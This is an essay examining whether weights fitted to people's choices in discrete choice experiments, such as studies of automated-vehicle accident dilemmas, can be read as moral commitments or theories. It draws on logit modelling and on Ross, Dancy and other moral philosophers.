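# Can a set of trade-off weights be read as a moral theory? What choices do and do not show about morality

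## What are trade-off weights, and what is a moral theory?

A trade-off weight is a number that represents how much one feature of an outcome counts for or against choosing it, relative to the outcome's other features. Researchers estimate these weights by asking people to choose repeatedly between outcomes that differ in known ways, such as how many people die or are injured and whether a law is broken. They then use a statistical model to calculate a weight for each feature, and the full list is called a weight vector. Economists developed the technique to study how people travel and shop. Researchers have since applied it to choices with lives at stake, and some of them interpret the resulting weights as a record of what a person or a society considers morally important. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues,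 2025) presents its model as an encoding of societal moral preferences. Researchers have also used the Moral Machine, an online platform where visitors choose between accidents involving self-driving cars, to describe the moral preferences of whole cultures.

Whether a set of trade-off weights can be read as a moral theory is a question for moral philosophy as much as for statistics. A moral theory is an account of which acts are permissible and why. It is not obvious that a list of numbers can be a moral theory, or even good evidence for one.

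### How choices become weights

The data come from a choice experiment. *Discrete Choice Experiments* (Lancsar, Fiebig and Hole, 2017), a guide for health economists, describes the usual form. A survey presents each respondent with several choice sets, each containing two or more options that differ in the levels of a fixed list of features. The researcher sets those levels so that the features do not all rise and fall together and the choices show their separate effects.

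Even a short list of features produces more combinations than anyone could answer. The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments* describes a survey on nuclear power in Italy, with 1,200 respondents and five features, such as distance from the plant and reduction of nuclear waste. The researchers cut the 576 possible combinations down to 64 pairs, which they split into eight blocks of eight. A design of this kind measures the effect of each feature on its own, but not how one feature changes the importance of another. The Italian survey also let respondents reject both options, and about 23% of them did so every time. A survey that offers only a choice between two accidents gives respondents no way to record that they think both choices are wrong.

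Now suppose that the outcomes are road accidents and the features are the numbers of deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries. The simplest model gives each outcome a total:

V = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + ...

Each x is the amount of a feature and each w is its trade-off weight. In an invented example, the weights are −2.0 for a death, −0.4 for a serious injury and −0.02 for a minor injury. An accident with one death then totals −2.0, as does one with five serious injuries or 100 minor ones. An accident with six serious injuries totals −2.4, so it counts as worse than the one with a single death.

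People do not choose the higher total every time, and the logit model allows for this. It turns the totals of two options, A and B, into a chance of choosing A:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

Under the formula, respondents with these weights who had to choose between one death and six serious injuries would choose the death about 60% of the time. With five serious injuries instead of six, they would choose the death exactly half the time. A researcher who reports that one death "equals" five serious injuries means only that respondents are equally likely to choose either one.

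Estimation infers the weights from the choices. If 60 respondents in 100 choose the death over the six serious injuries, the two totals must differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. One pair gives only one difference, but with many pairs, software can search for the weights that make all the observed choices most probable.

The model accounts for the other 40% with a random term, which Lancsar and colleagues describe as everything that affects the choice but that the analyst does not observe. The same percentage could come from sixty people who would always choose the death and forty who never would, or from a hundred people who each waver. More elaborate versions of the model let the weights differ from person to person, but they need repeated choices by the same people to tell firm disagreement from wavering.

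### Why only the ratios mean anything

In its full form the logit model multiplies every total by a further number, the scale, which is large when choices are steady and small when they are erratic. The choices cannot fix the scale and the weights separately. If a researcher doubles both the total and the random term of every option, the option that comes out on top is still the same one. By convention the researcher therefore sets the scale to one, and the printed weights absorb it. Three groups of respondents who trade injuries against deaths at the same rates, but choose with different degrees of randomness, would yield these results:

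| Choices | Estimated weights (death, serious, minor) | Chance of choosing one death over six serious injuries | Chance of choosing one death over one minor injury | Serious injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random | −1.0, −0.2, −0.01 | 55% | 27% | 5 |
| As in the example | −2.0, −0.4, −0.02 | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Less random | −6.0, −1.2, −0.06 | 77% | 0.3% | 5 |

The groups share the same trade-off rates and differ only in how reliably they act on them. Reading the weight on a death as a measure of how much people care about death would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the steadiest group cares six times as much as the most erratic one. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, shows that every option becomes equally likely as the scale falls towards zero, and that the option with the higher total is always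 chosen as the scale grows without limit. The slides also warn that the scale exists even though it can't be identified. It is part of every weight and cancels out only when one weight is divided by another.

The size of a weight also depends on the units. If the researcher counts minor injuries in tens, the weight of −0.02 becomes −0.2, though nothing else has changed. *Preferences for prenatal diagnosis of sickle‐cell disorder* therefore converted coefficients into ratios before comparing potential patients with health-care providers. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a systematic review, reports that pooling groups with different scales had left some published coefficients uninterpretable.

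Taking the ratio of two weights removes the scale, but not every effect of the analyst's decisions. Lancsar and colleagues reanalyse a survey on drugs for people with an irregular heartbeat, in which the options differed in the risk of stroke, the risk of bleeding, cost and some other features. The weight on a lower risk of stroke is 0.698 in the plain logit model and 0.774, or 11% more, in a model that allows for lasting differences in how respondents view treatment as such. Dividing this weight by the weight on cost gives the amount people would pay for one percentage point less risk, which rises only from about 68 to about 71 Australian dollars a month. But the amount falls to about 50 when the analysis uses respondents' full rankings of the options instead of their first choices alone.

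The straight-line form of the sum, in which each additional injury counts the same, is one of those decisions. The weights imply by arithmetic that 100 minor injuries equal one death, even if no respondent saw an accident with more than ten injured people. A researcher can test the straight line within the range the survey covered by estimating a separate weight for each number of injuries shown and plotting the results. Beyond that range the straight line is an extrapolation, and moral disagreement tends to be sharpest about such extrapolations, where many small harms are weighed against one large one.

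Ratios can also leave it unclear why people give some deaths more weight than others. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) starts from an earlier choice experiment in which respondents gave a death caused by a software bug in an automated vehicle about four times the weight of a death caused by a conventional vehicle. For deaths caused by hacking, the factor was 5.5. These figures are clear as rates of exchange, but they are compatible with several explanations. Respondents may have thought such deaths worse in themselves, blamed the manufacturer, or wanted to discourage a technology they mistrusted.

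The model also doesn't require people to add anything up. Louviere, Flynn and Carson write in the *Journal of Choice Modelling* that a person's ranking of all the combinations can be represented as if the person had combined the features by adding or multiplying. The sum describes a pattern in the choices, which the person may have made by following a rule of thumb or a principle, or out of revulsion.

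### From train journeys to moral choices

The methods came from a part of economics far removed from ethics. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that before the 1960s economists used their theory mostly as a logical tool for thinking through how markets and policies work. When they applied it to data, the data described whole markets or national economies, and they usually treated the market as one large consumer. That was of little use for studying yes-or-no choices by individuals. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, he began working towards a solution in 1965, when a student at Berkeley asked him for help with data on where the California highway department had decided to put its freeways. The resulting paper, *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, was not published until 1976.

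Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from choices with real consequences, and "stated" when they infer it from answers to hypothetical questions. McFadden's best-known test of his logit model used real journeys. In the early 1970s, his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco before the new BART railway opened. According to his account in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that about 15% of journeys to work would be by BART, his model predicted 6.3%, and the share in 1975 was 6.2%. He had arrived at the model by thinking about a population with different tastes, in which a change in cost leads some people to switch options, so the probability of a choice originally meant the share of the population who would make it.

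Choice experiments introduced the hypothetical questions. They are based on the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 idea that people value a good for the bundle of characteristics it has. Jordan Louviere and David Hensher turned this into a survey method in the early 1980s, and it spread from transport and marketing to environmental policy and health. Stated preferences have a weakness, which is that respondents' answers have no consequences for them. But a survey can be designed to vary the features enough, and independently enough, to separate their effects, which is often impossible with records of actual behaviour. For deaths and injuries there is seldom an alternative to a survey, because few people ever face a choice between, say, one death and six serious injuries, and researchers could not arrange one.

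Chorus (2015), in *Models of moral decision making*, observed that economists and psychologists had written a great deal about moral choices, but specialists in choice modelling had rarely considered them. A research programme intended to change this is listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, where its page describes the field's theory as having a "blind spot" for moral choice. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Models of moral decision making*, introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Choice Modelling* on the subject and attributed the neglect to the field's origins. Its models were built for choices that are optimal given a consumer's preferences and budget, not for choices that are "right, given one's moral preferences" and the constraints of norms and law. The issue's four papers covered taboo trade-offs and altruism within households, altruism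 and air pollution, ways of funding health and social care in the United Kingdom, and consumers' willingness to pay for better conditions in the gig economy.

Researchers disagree about how much the old model needs to change for this work. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and concluded that the usual models take no account of moral costs and benefits, and that applying them to moral decisions risks misguided policy. They point out that people facing such decisions often rely on emotion and rules of thumb. One response is to add the moral cost to the model. Chorus, Pudane and colleagues, in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, did this for people who find it wrong to trade certain things against each other at all, such as friendship against money. They kept the logit model and added a penalty for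 any option that involves such a trade. Such a penalty may well improve the fit, but it treats the feeling that something is not for sale as one more factor to be weighed against the others, and a person who has that feeling might not recognise it in the result.

### What a moral theory contains

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) separates a theory of how good or bad things are from a theory of which acts are permissible. Someone can believe that a world with one death is better than a world with six serious injuries without having any view on what a driver, a surgeon or a government may do to bring about the better world. From here on, "moral theory" means a theory of which acts are permissible, since that is the kind that guides action. Many such theories rest on a view of what is good, but getting from what is good to what is permissible requires a separate claim,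 which philosophers dispute.

Dietrich and List distinguish the verdicts of a theory of the permissible from its reasons. The verdicts make up the theory's deontic content, which Dietrich and List describe formally as a function that takes each situation, with its available options, and returns the permissible ones. It may return one option, several, or, in a true moral dilemma, none. The reasons explain why those options are permissible. Two doctors may hold different theories with the same deontic content. Both may agree in every case that they must not disclose a patient's records, one because patients who fear disclosure will stay away from treatment, the other because patients have a right to keep their records private.

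For a choice between one death and six serious injuries, the deontic content of a theory can be that only the death is permissible, only the injuries are, both are, or neither is. The logit model gives the probability that a respondent chooses an option, such as 60%, which is not a verdict about what is permissible. To get a verdict from the weights, someone has to add a rule, for instance that only the option with the higher total is permissible. The rule may be natural, but it comes from the person who applies the model and not from the respondents' choices.

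One family of moral theories is consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines which acts are right. Suppose a doctor has five doses of a drug. One patient needs all five to survive, and five others need one dose each. If the six patients are alike in every other way that matters to the outcome, a consequentialist will say that the doctor must save the five, because more people live.

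Utilitarianism is the best-known version of consequentialism, and it holds that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. Other consequentialists can disagree about what makes an outcome good. Suppose one policy leaves two people with 10 units of welfare each, and another leaves one of them with 25 and the other with none. A utilitarian prefers the unequal policy because its total is 25 rather than 20. A consequentialist who thinks equality makes an outcome better may prefer the equal one.

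Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong or required for reasons other than the value of their outcomes. Smeele and colleagues mention the decision to give a patient care out of respect for the patient's right to it, even though the care would have done more good elsewhere. A deontologist can defend this decision while accepting that its outcome is worse. A constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have the better outcome. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. A constraint against killing forbids this. Most deontologists accept some constraints, but many also think that numbers matter a great deal when no constraint is at stake. A deontologist and a utilitarian may therefore give the same answer in the case of the doctor with the five doses.

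### What choices could "reveal"

What predicts a choice, what the chooser is committed to, and what is right are three questions with quite different answers. The phrase "revealed preference" makes it natural to say that choices reveal a morality, which conflates the three.

We can test whether trade-off weights predict choices by observing further choices. If the rate of one death to five serious injuries correctly forecasts what respondents choose in new cases, the weights are good predictors, however respondents reached their decisions. But an accurate forecast can imply little about people's reasons. McFadden's railway forecast was accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, yet he later judged that his team had been right partly "for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus.

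A moral commitment is a principle or priority that a person would stand by on reflection and accept being held to. To find out whether the rate of one to five is a commitment, we would have to ask the respondent, who may never have thought of it, whether they stand by it on reflection. The answers may also reflect more than moral preferences. Smeele and colleagues cite John Harsanyi, an economist and philosopher, who held that people have both moral preferences and personal ones, which concern their own interests and those of people close to them. A cyclist who answers a survey about accidents between cars and bicycles may draw on both, and we can't tell from the estimated weight on a cyclist's death how much each contributed.

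The moral question is whether the rate itself is right, and whether anyone may trade deaths against injuries in the case at hand. Chorus and colleagues pass quickly over the gap between what people choose and what is right at the end of their editorial, where they call models of people's moral choices "an obvious candidate" for giving artificial agents a moral compass. That would follow if the choices had normative authority, meaning that they settled what people ought to do and didn't only describe what people want. But moral preferences can be mistaken. If respondents consistently counted the death of someone from a despised minority as a tenth of any other death, the logit model would fit their choices very well, and the discount would still be wrong.

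## Do estimated weights on injuries and deaths reveal moral commitments?

Researchers who fit weights to moral choices often treat those weights as the values of the people who chose. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, represents each of 137 countries by 24 weights fitted to its residents' answers on the Moral Machine. It uses these weights to calculate how each country would decide 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas, and it describes the country as choosing in line with its moral preferences. To be included, a country needed a minimum number of answers and weights that reproduced at least half of the choices used to estimate them. This second requirement was a low bar, because tossing a coin would also reproduce about half.

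The case for describing weights in this way seldom appears in full. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. When researchers ask people which outcome is right or appropriate, and not which one they would like, the answers express moral judgements.
2. The choices show how people rank considerations that they could not rank if someone asked them directly.
3. The rankings are systematic, because a short list of weights predicts choices that played no part in estimating it.
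4. Where the weights change with the stakes, they show a morality that is sensitive to context, and not the absence of one.
5. A systematic ranking of moral considerations, which governs what a person judges to be right, is a moral commitment of that person.

It follows that the weights reveal moral commitments, which may differ from one context to another.

The wording of the questions makes it plausible that the answers are moral judgements. Gros and colleagues asked participants which of two outcomes they found more appropriate for an automated vehicle to bring about. A traveller who picks the faster train expresses no belief about the right thing to do, whereas Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, describe moral choices as driven by such beliefs.

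In language, people's choices can show more than they are able to state. English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", though few could explain the rule they are following. Moral priorities may work the same way. Hardly anyone can say how much worse a death is than a disability, but most people can choose between two accidents. In earlier studies, Gros and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of each consideration separately. Someone can rate both safety and legality as very important without saying which should give way, but they have to decide when choosing between two accidents.

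Weights can also change between contexts for moral reasons. A doctor may ignore who caused a crash when two patients are bleeding to death, but think it fair that the driver who caused it waits longer for treatment of a cut hand. These judgments are consistent, even though a researcher who estimated the weight on fault separately for grave and trivial injuries should expect two different numbers.

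### Ross and Dancy on weighing

Two ideas in this argument have a long history in moral philosophy. One is that morality consists of several considerations which people weigh against each other, and the other is that the weight of each depends on the circumstances. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, opposed the view that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He listed several duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs we have done, to return favours, to see that people get what they deserve, to do good to others, to improve ourselves, and to avoid injuring anyone. He thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to help. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what to do if no other morally significant consideration were present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes the theory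 as a pluralistic form of deontology.

When the duties conflict, Ross advises studying the situation until one seems more binding than the others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break that promise in order to help the victims of an accident. Ross thinks this is because the duty to relieve distress is weightier here, not simply because breaking the promise does more good. To show the difference, he imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while doing something else would produce 1,001 for another. He doubts that anyone would think the extra unit justifies breaking the promise, though a much larger gain might.

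A weighted sum can allow a promise to be broken for a large gain but not a small one. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it counts as a loss of 200. Then producing 1,001 units instead would not justify breaking it, but producing 1,300 would. Ross, however, would not have accepted any fixed weight for a promise. He writes that each duty is "more or less incumbent" according to the circumstances, and Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, reads him as holding that the same consideration can weigh more in one situation than in another. On that reading, we should expect the weights of a person who thinks morally to shift with the stakes.

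Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, goes further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines this as the view that the rightness of an act depends on how the relevant features combine in the particular case, and not at all on moral principles. In a passage that Berker quotes, Dancy claims that a reason in one situation may disappear or reverse in another, and that reasons need not combine by simple addition. For example, having borrowed a book is usually a reason to return it to the lender, but particularists argue that it is no reason at all if the lender stole it.

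Both philosophers' views also raise difficulties for the argument. Ross thought that people can know the general duties, but that their verdict on a particular case is only a probable opinion. He compared reaching a verdict to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from the merits and defects of its parts. A choice experiment collects such verdicts, which he considered the least certain part of moral thinking. He also denied that any principle leads from the separate duties to the overall verdict, but a weight vector with a rule for choosing the higher total is such a principle. If Ross is right, the weights can summarise a person's past verdicts but cannot settle a new case.

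Dancy's view leads to a different problem. Berker argues that if reasons vary as much as particularists claim, we can no longer say what a reason is. He imagines a version of Newton's physics in which the pull of one particle on another depends on all the other particles present, and no formula covers how the separate pulls combine. Saying that one particle exerts a certain force on another would then mean nothing. Estimated weights can lose their meaning in the same way. A researcher who may estimate new weights whenever the old ones fail can describe any series of choices, even one produced by tossing a coin, as a morality sensitive to context.

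The argument is therefore most convincing when the researcher names a few contexts in advance and the weights hold steady within each. Some considerations may not vary at all. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects to Dancy that if an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, this seems always to count against it. He adds that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. The borrowed book may be one such example, since the question of who has a right to the book is arguably what matters, and it matters just as much after we learn of the theft. Similarly, a weight that shifts between contexts may belong to a feature that only stands in for what people care about.

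### The ethical goal function

The study by Gros and colleagues is a good test of the argument because the researchers divided the cases by severity before they ran the survey. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students, and kept 87 after checks on attention and consistency. Each participant completed 24 of 30 tasks. Each task offered two actions by an automated vehicle, which differed in six attributes, and the option to choose neither. Each action led to a severe injury or a death in the high-harm tasks ("critical" in the paper), and to a minor injury or none in the low-harm tasks. The researchers then estimated a separate logit model for each group of tasks. The table below lists each attribute's levels and weights in the same order, with a dash for any level that did not occur.

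| Attribute | Levels | Weights, high harm | Weights, low harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | none / minor injury / severe injury / death | – / – / 0.45 / −0.70 | 1.09 / −0.03 / – / – |
| Psychological damage | none / low / moderate / severe trauma | – / – / −0.99 / −1.54 | 0.02 / −0.19 / −0.53 / −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility for the danger | full / partial / none / victim of external factors | 0 / −1.40 / −1.89 / −1.47 | −0.23 / −0.34 / −0.72 / −0.91 |
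| Victim's age ("fair innings") | over 80 / 50–70 / 20–49 / child | 0 / −0.33 / −1.77 / −1.30 | −0.48 / −0.29 / −0.63 / −0.80 |
| Legality of the action | legal / minor / moderate / severe violation | 0 / −1.71 / −1.24 / −1.87 | 0.02 / −0.58 / −0.65 / −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | minimal / low / moderate / high | 0 / 0.49 / −0.41 / −0.60 | −0.34 / −0.32 / −0.54 / −1.00 |

Gros and colleagues want to use such weights in an "ethical goal function", a formula with which an automated vehicle would rate its options. They base it on augmented utilitarianism, which they describe as combining consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, the tradition that judges acts by the character they express. The framework comes from Aliman and Kester's *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Classical utilitarianism assigns value to outcomes alone, whereas Aliman and Kester assign it to the whole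 transition from the starting situation through the action to the outcome. They also make this value depend on the mental states of the people evaluating the transition. They match virtue ethics with the agent, deontology with the action and consequentialism with the outcome, and claim that their framework covers all three.

The claim to combine three traditions means only that the sum may include features that matter to each tradition, such as the legality of the action. A deontologist can think an act is forbidden without thinking that it should lose a certain number of points. The study also covers the traditions unevenly. By its own classification, five of the six attributes in the experiment describe whoever or whatever suffers the harm, and one, legality, describes the action. None describes the agent, which is the focus of virtue ethics according to Aliman and Kester. The classification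 does include attributes of the agent, but these are the car's punctuality, preservation and energy use, and the researchers left them out of the experiment.

Aliman and Kester say that augmented utilitarianism is not a normative theory. It identifies what a society should want a machine to do if it wants to maximise expected utility, not what people ought to do. They also doubt that observed choices are good enough to supply the numbers. They argue that, because of cognitive biases, what people choose can differ from what they would value once they experienced it, and they suggest using virtual reality to let people experience simulated outcomes first. The paper that introduced the framework therefore gives little support to the idea that choices between written descriptions reveal moral commitments.

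The weights did predict choices, however. Gros and colleagues repeatedly estimated them from four-fifths of the data and used them to predict the remaining fifth. Excluding the 3.4% of answers in which participants chose neither action, the predictions were right 63.8% of the time on average, and between 57.5% and 66.6% in the separate rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Gros and colleagues also report a strong fit, of 0.43 for high-harm and 0.46 for low-harm tasks, on a measure that is zero for a model that treats all three options as equally likely. Much of this fit comes from how rarely participants chose neither action. A model that included only this fact, and split the other answers evenly between the two actions, would score about 0.26.

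Participants did not agree much. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.29, below the conventional minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions. When two options are about equally popular, an alpha of 0.29 means that two participants gave different answers to the same task a little more than a third of the time.

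Such disagreement limits how accurate any single set of weights could be, since one forecast per task cannot match people who answer it differently. Even a forecast that always named the majority's choice would be right only about three-quarters of the time. Compared with that maximum, 63.8% is better than it looks, and it supports the claim that the choices are systematic. That claim is about the group, though, and a participant may be perfectly systematic and still have quite different weights from the average.

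### What the coefficients identify

In the high-harm tasks the weight on a severe injury is positive, at 0.455, and the weight on a death is −0.697. This does not mean that participants liked severe injuries. Every action in these tasks led to one or the other, so the choices carry information only about the difference:

0.455 − (−0.697) = 1.152

A researcher could subtract 0.455 from both weights, making them 0 and −1.152, and the model would predict the same choices. The difference of 1.152 between the weights means that, all else equal, participants would choose the severe injury over the death about 76% of the time.

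The same is true of every other attribute. Gros and colleagues explain that the first level of each attribute is a baseline with a weight of zero, but the low-harm weights do not follow this convention. Among them, "fully responsible" has a weight of −0.23 and "minimal" environmental harm has a weight of −0.34. The paper reports 23 and 25 parameters, which are the totals we get if we count every level and every constant and fix none of them at zero. We can therefore interpret only the differences between weights within an attribute, not a single weight by itself.

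The most important priority in the goal function comes from a fixed rule, not from the estimated weights. The rule makes the vehicle choose an action that causes a minor injury or none over one that causes a severe injury or a death, regardless of the law, the victim's age or any other attribute. No task asked participants to choose between these two groups, because the researchers expected them always to avoid the graver harm, in which case the other attributes would have had no effect. The paper justifies the rule by the behaviour of participants in a pilot study, and the pilot it describes had ten participants. Most people may well have this priority, but the 2,088 choices in the main study do not show it.

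Among the high-harm tasks themselves, the weights lead to some strange conclusions. Take two actions that differ only in physical harm and legality. One kills a person and is fully legal. The other severely injures a person and commits a minor infraction, for which the paper's example is briefly crossing into a bus lane to avoid an obstacle. Their totals are:

Death, fully legal: −0.697 + 0 = −0.70

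Severe injury, minor infraction: 0.455 − 1.71 = −1.26

The goal function picks the higher total, so the vehicle would kill someone to stay out of the bus lane. If the weights were moral commitments, this group of Dutch students would value staying out of a bus lane above a person's life, which conflicts with their direct answers. When the researchers asked which attributes should always count, every participant named physical harm and only 13% named legality, while 21% said that legality should never count. Under the same weights, a minor infraction is also worse than a moderate one, and harm to an adult under 50 is worse than harm to a child.

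The study's design suggests that these weights may reflect sparse data. Only 12 of the 30 tasks involved high harm. Each shows how popular one action was relative to the other, so the model has to estimate 14 differences between levels from 12 comparisons. Any further information must come from how often participants rejected both actions, which they did only 72 times in the whole study, including the low-harm tasks. A defender of the moral reading could reply that the weights are priorities people have but cannot articulate, but sparse data is a simpler explanation.

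With so little information, the estimates depend heavily on one another. Gros and colleagues found correlations stronger than 0.8 between 13 pairs of estimates in the high-harm model and 30 pairs in the low-harm model. When two estimates are this closely linked, the data can hardly separate them, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other with little loss of fit. Gros and colleagues interpret some of these correlations psychologically, for example as a sign that participants mentally group different kinds of lawbreaking together. They acknowledge in one case that the study design may be responsible. That is the better explanation in general, because the correlations are between estimates and depend on which levels appeared together in the tasks.

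To address the problem, the researchers dropped or merged the most troublesome weights before testing the forecasts, leaving about 14 in each model. They report that all of these had the expected signs. But the 63.8% accuracy is therefore a result for the reduced models, not for the fuller models whose weights appear in the tables and might be read as moral commitments.

### Did the priorities change with the stakes?

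Gros and colleagues conclude that the weight of moral principles shifts with the severity of the harm. In one of their main examples, the weight on harming someone who bears no responsibility for the danger is about −1.90 in the high-harm tasks and −0.72 in the low-harm ones. They take this to show that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. That would be the kind of sensitivity to context that Ross describes, but they compare the weights without accounting for their scale.

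The two models are fitted to separate sets of choices, so each has its own unknown scale built into its weights. If participants had the same priorities throughout but took less care over low-harm tasks because less seemed to depend on them, every weight in the low-harm model would shrink, which would look like a loss of moral concern.

A change in scale would, however, shrink everything by the same factor, which we can check by comparing attributes. If we simply divide the weight on "no responsibility" by the weight on a severe legal violation, the ratio falls from about 1.01 in high-harm tasks to 0.73 in low-harm tasks. That is a much smaller drop than the one from 1.90 to 0.72. But the low-harm weights lack a zero baseline, so the like-for-like comparison is between differences, such as "no responsibility" minus "fully responsible". Calculated in this way, the ratio falls from 1.01 to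 0.49. The same differences for other attributes are as follows:

| Difference between levels | High harm | Low harm | Low harm divided by high harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child instead of a person over 80 | −1.30 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| No responsibility instead of full | −1.89 | −0.49 | 0.26 |
| Severe violation instead of fully legal | −1.87 | −1.01 | 0.54 |
| High environmental harm instead of minimal | −0.60 | −0.66 | 1.10 |
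| Severe trauma instead of moderate distress | −0.55 | −1.46 | 2.65 |

If only the scale had changed, every number in the last column would be the same. They range from 0.25 to 2.65, so differences in randomness alone can't explain the pattern. If we take the estimates at face value, some priorities changed relative to others, which gives some support to the moral reading.

The estimated weights do not show which priorities changed. Responsibility counts about half as much relative to legality in the low-harm tasks as in the high-harm ones, but roughly the same relative to age. Perhaps responsibility and age became less important when the stakes were low, or perhaps legality, the environment and psychological trauma became more important. Because the scale is unknown, the choices fit either description, and part of the fall from 1.90 to 0.72 may reflect noisier answers. The low-harm model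 fits slightly better than the high-harm model, which is weak evidence against noisier answers, but fit also depends on how much the options in each task differed.

The differences are also imprecise. In the high-harm model, the standard error on the weight for a child is 0.66, half the size of the weight. The weights for physical harm also show why sizes should not be compared across the two models. The step from no injury to a minor one has a weight of 1.12 in the low-harm model, and the step from severe injury to death has a weight of 1.15 in the high-harm model. These weights are similar even though the difference between a disability and death is much greater than the difference between no injury and a small fracture, because they measure only how reliably participants avoided the worse of the two options they saw.

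The scale doesn't affect what the vehicle would do in either context, but it matters when an argument uses a shift in weights between contexts as evidence of moral commitments.

### What the survey could not record

Better estimates would still describe only the considerations on the researchers' list. Only 19% of the participants thought that the six attributes completely defined the decision, while 33% said they did not and 48% answered "maybe". Some wanted to include injuries to the people in the vehicle, and many asked for more context, such as the weather. When a survey omits a factor that people care about, that factor's influence on their choices becomes part of the random term or, if people associate it with a listed attribute, part of that attribute's weight. For example, a participant may assume that a vehicle running a red light is endangering people the description does not mention.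 The weight on a severe violation would then include concern for those people, so it would be a mistake to read it as respect for the law.

Participants also described priorities that depend on how the attributes combine. Several said that responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child. This is a modest example of Dancy's point, and the model cannot represent it because, within each context, it gives responsibility the same weight for victims of every age. We know this only because the researchers also asked participants to explain their choices in their own words.

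Some commitments would not fit on any list of attributes, because they concern the vehicle's decisions as a whole. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants a decision rule not to impose harm disproportionately on protected groups. Whether sparing a particular person serves this aim depends on whom the rule spares in all the other accidents, so a choice between two outcomes of a single accident cannot express it. Flanigan and Si show that researchers cannot detect the most extreme priorities of this kind from such choices, even if they suspect that people have them.

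They also question whether the random part of people's answers is random. A person who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have strong convictions on both sides and no settled view about which should prevail. If the survey requires an answer, the person may choose arbitrarily, and a logit model treats the result as noise. It would treat indifference the same way, as when someone must choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Yet these two people differ greatly in their moral commitments, since the first cares a great deal about both options and the second cares about neither.

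Gros and colleagues let participants choose neither action. Participants rarely did, so the researchers infer that they were generally comfortable choosing between the two. But the paper describes this option both as rejecting the two actions and as the vehicle taking no action. Participants might have picked it because they could not decide, or because they believed that a car must not select its victims. Others may have avoided it because they thought doing nothing would make the accident worse.

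### Dispositions and commitments

Even if a better study overcame all these problems and produced a precise and complete set of weights for one person, the weights would describe a tendency to choose in certain ways. A moral commitment also requires the person to endorse that tendency on reflection, but the argument from weights to commitments assumes that a systematic ranking is enough.

The participants' use of age shows how a disposition can differ from a commitment. The weights in both models favour sparing children and younger adults over people above 80. Yet many participants found it ethically problematic to take age into account, and some doubted that they had done so consistently. When participants were asked directly, 10% said that age should always count and 12% that it never should. Gros and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated principles and practical choices. If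 a participant believes that age is irrelevant but spares the child anyway, the weight on age describes a tendency that the participant rejects. Similarly, we would not say that a smoker who keeps trying to quit is committed to smoking, even if we could accurately predict when they will smoke next.

One reply is that conduct can be better evidence of people's values than what they say. An employer may sincerely say he hires on merit alone, but if he rejects every applicant with a foreign name, we judge his values by his decisions. People misdescribe their values because they want to look good, or because they have never had to apply them. A participant who says that age should not matter may be repeating a respectable principle without holding it, and may discover this only when a child's life is one of the options.

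The reply is right that people's claims about their own morals can be false. But the employer's decisions show that he is prejudiced, not that he is morally committed to discrimination. If someone showed him the pattern, he might be ashamed of it and try to change. Survey answers are also a weak form of conduct, because participants give up nothing when they choose between two imaginary accidents. In that respect, their choice is more like a declaration than like turning down an applicant.

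However, a participant's unease about a choice does not prove that they reject it. Ross observed that when we rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress, we still feel compunction, because the duty to keep the promise remains. Similarly, a participant may believe that everyone has a claim to equal treatment but that the child's claim to a longer life outweighs it here, and so regret the choice while thinking it correct. Some participants defended such choices, explaining that they would rather let a person over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. For them, priority for the young may be a commitment, while for others it may be an impulse they would disown, and the estimated weight on age combines the two.

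To tell them apart, a researcher could show people the pattern in their choices and ask whether they accept it. Gros and colleagues plan a similar test. Participants will watch simulations of the vehicle's decisions, learn which attributes it prioritized and why, and judge whether the decisions match their ethical expectations. But each participant would be judging weights estimated from the whole sample. To find out what a particular person is committed to, the researcher would have to show that person their own weights, explain unwelcome consequences, such as a death for the sake of a bus lane, and ask which weights they would still defend.

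## Can a weighted sum express a deontological or a consequentialist theory?

If a person examines their own trade-off weights and endorses every one, the weights are moral commitments, but they may still not amount to the person's moral theory. Choosing the option with the highest weighted total gives a verdict in every case, but some fairly ordinary moral views lead to verdicts that no weighted sum can produce.

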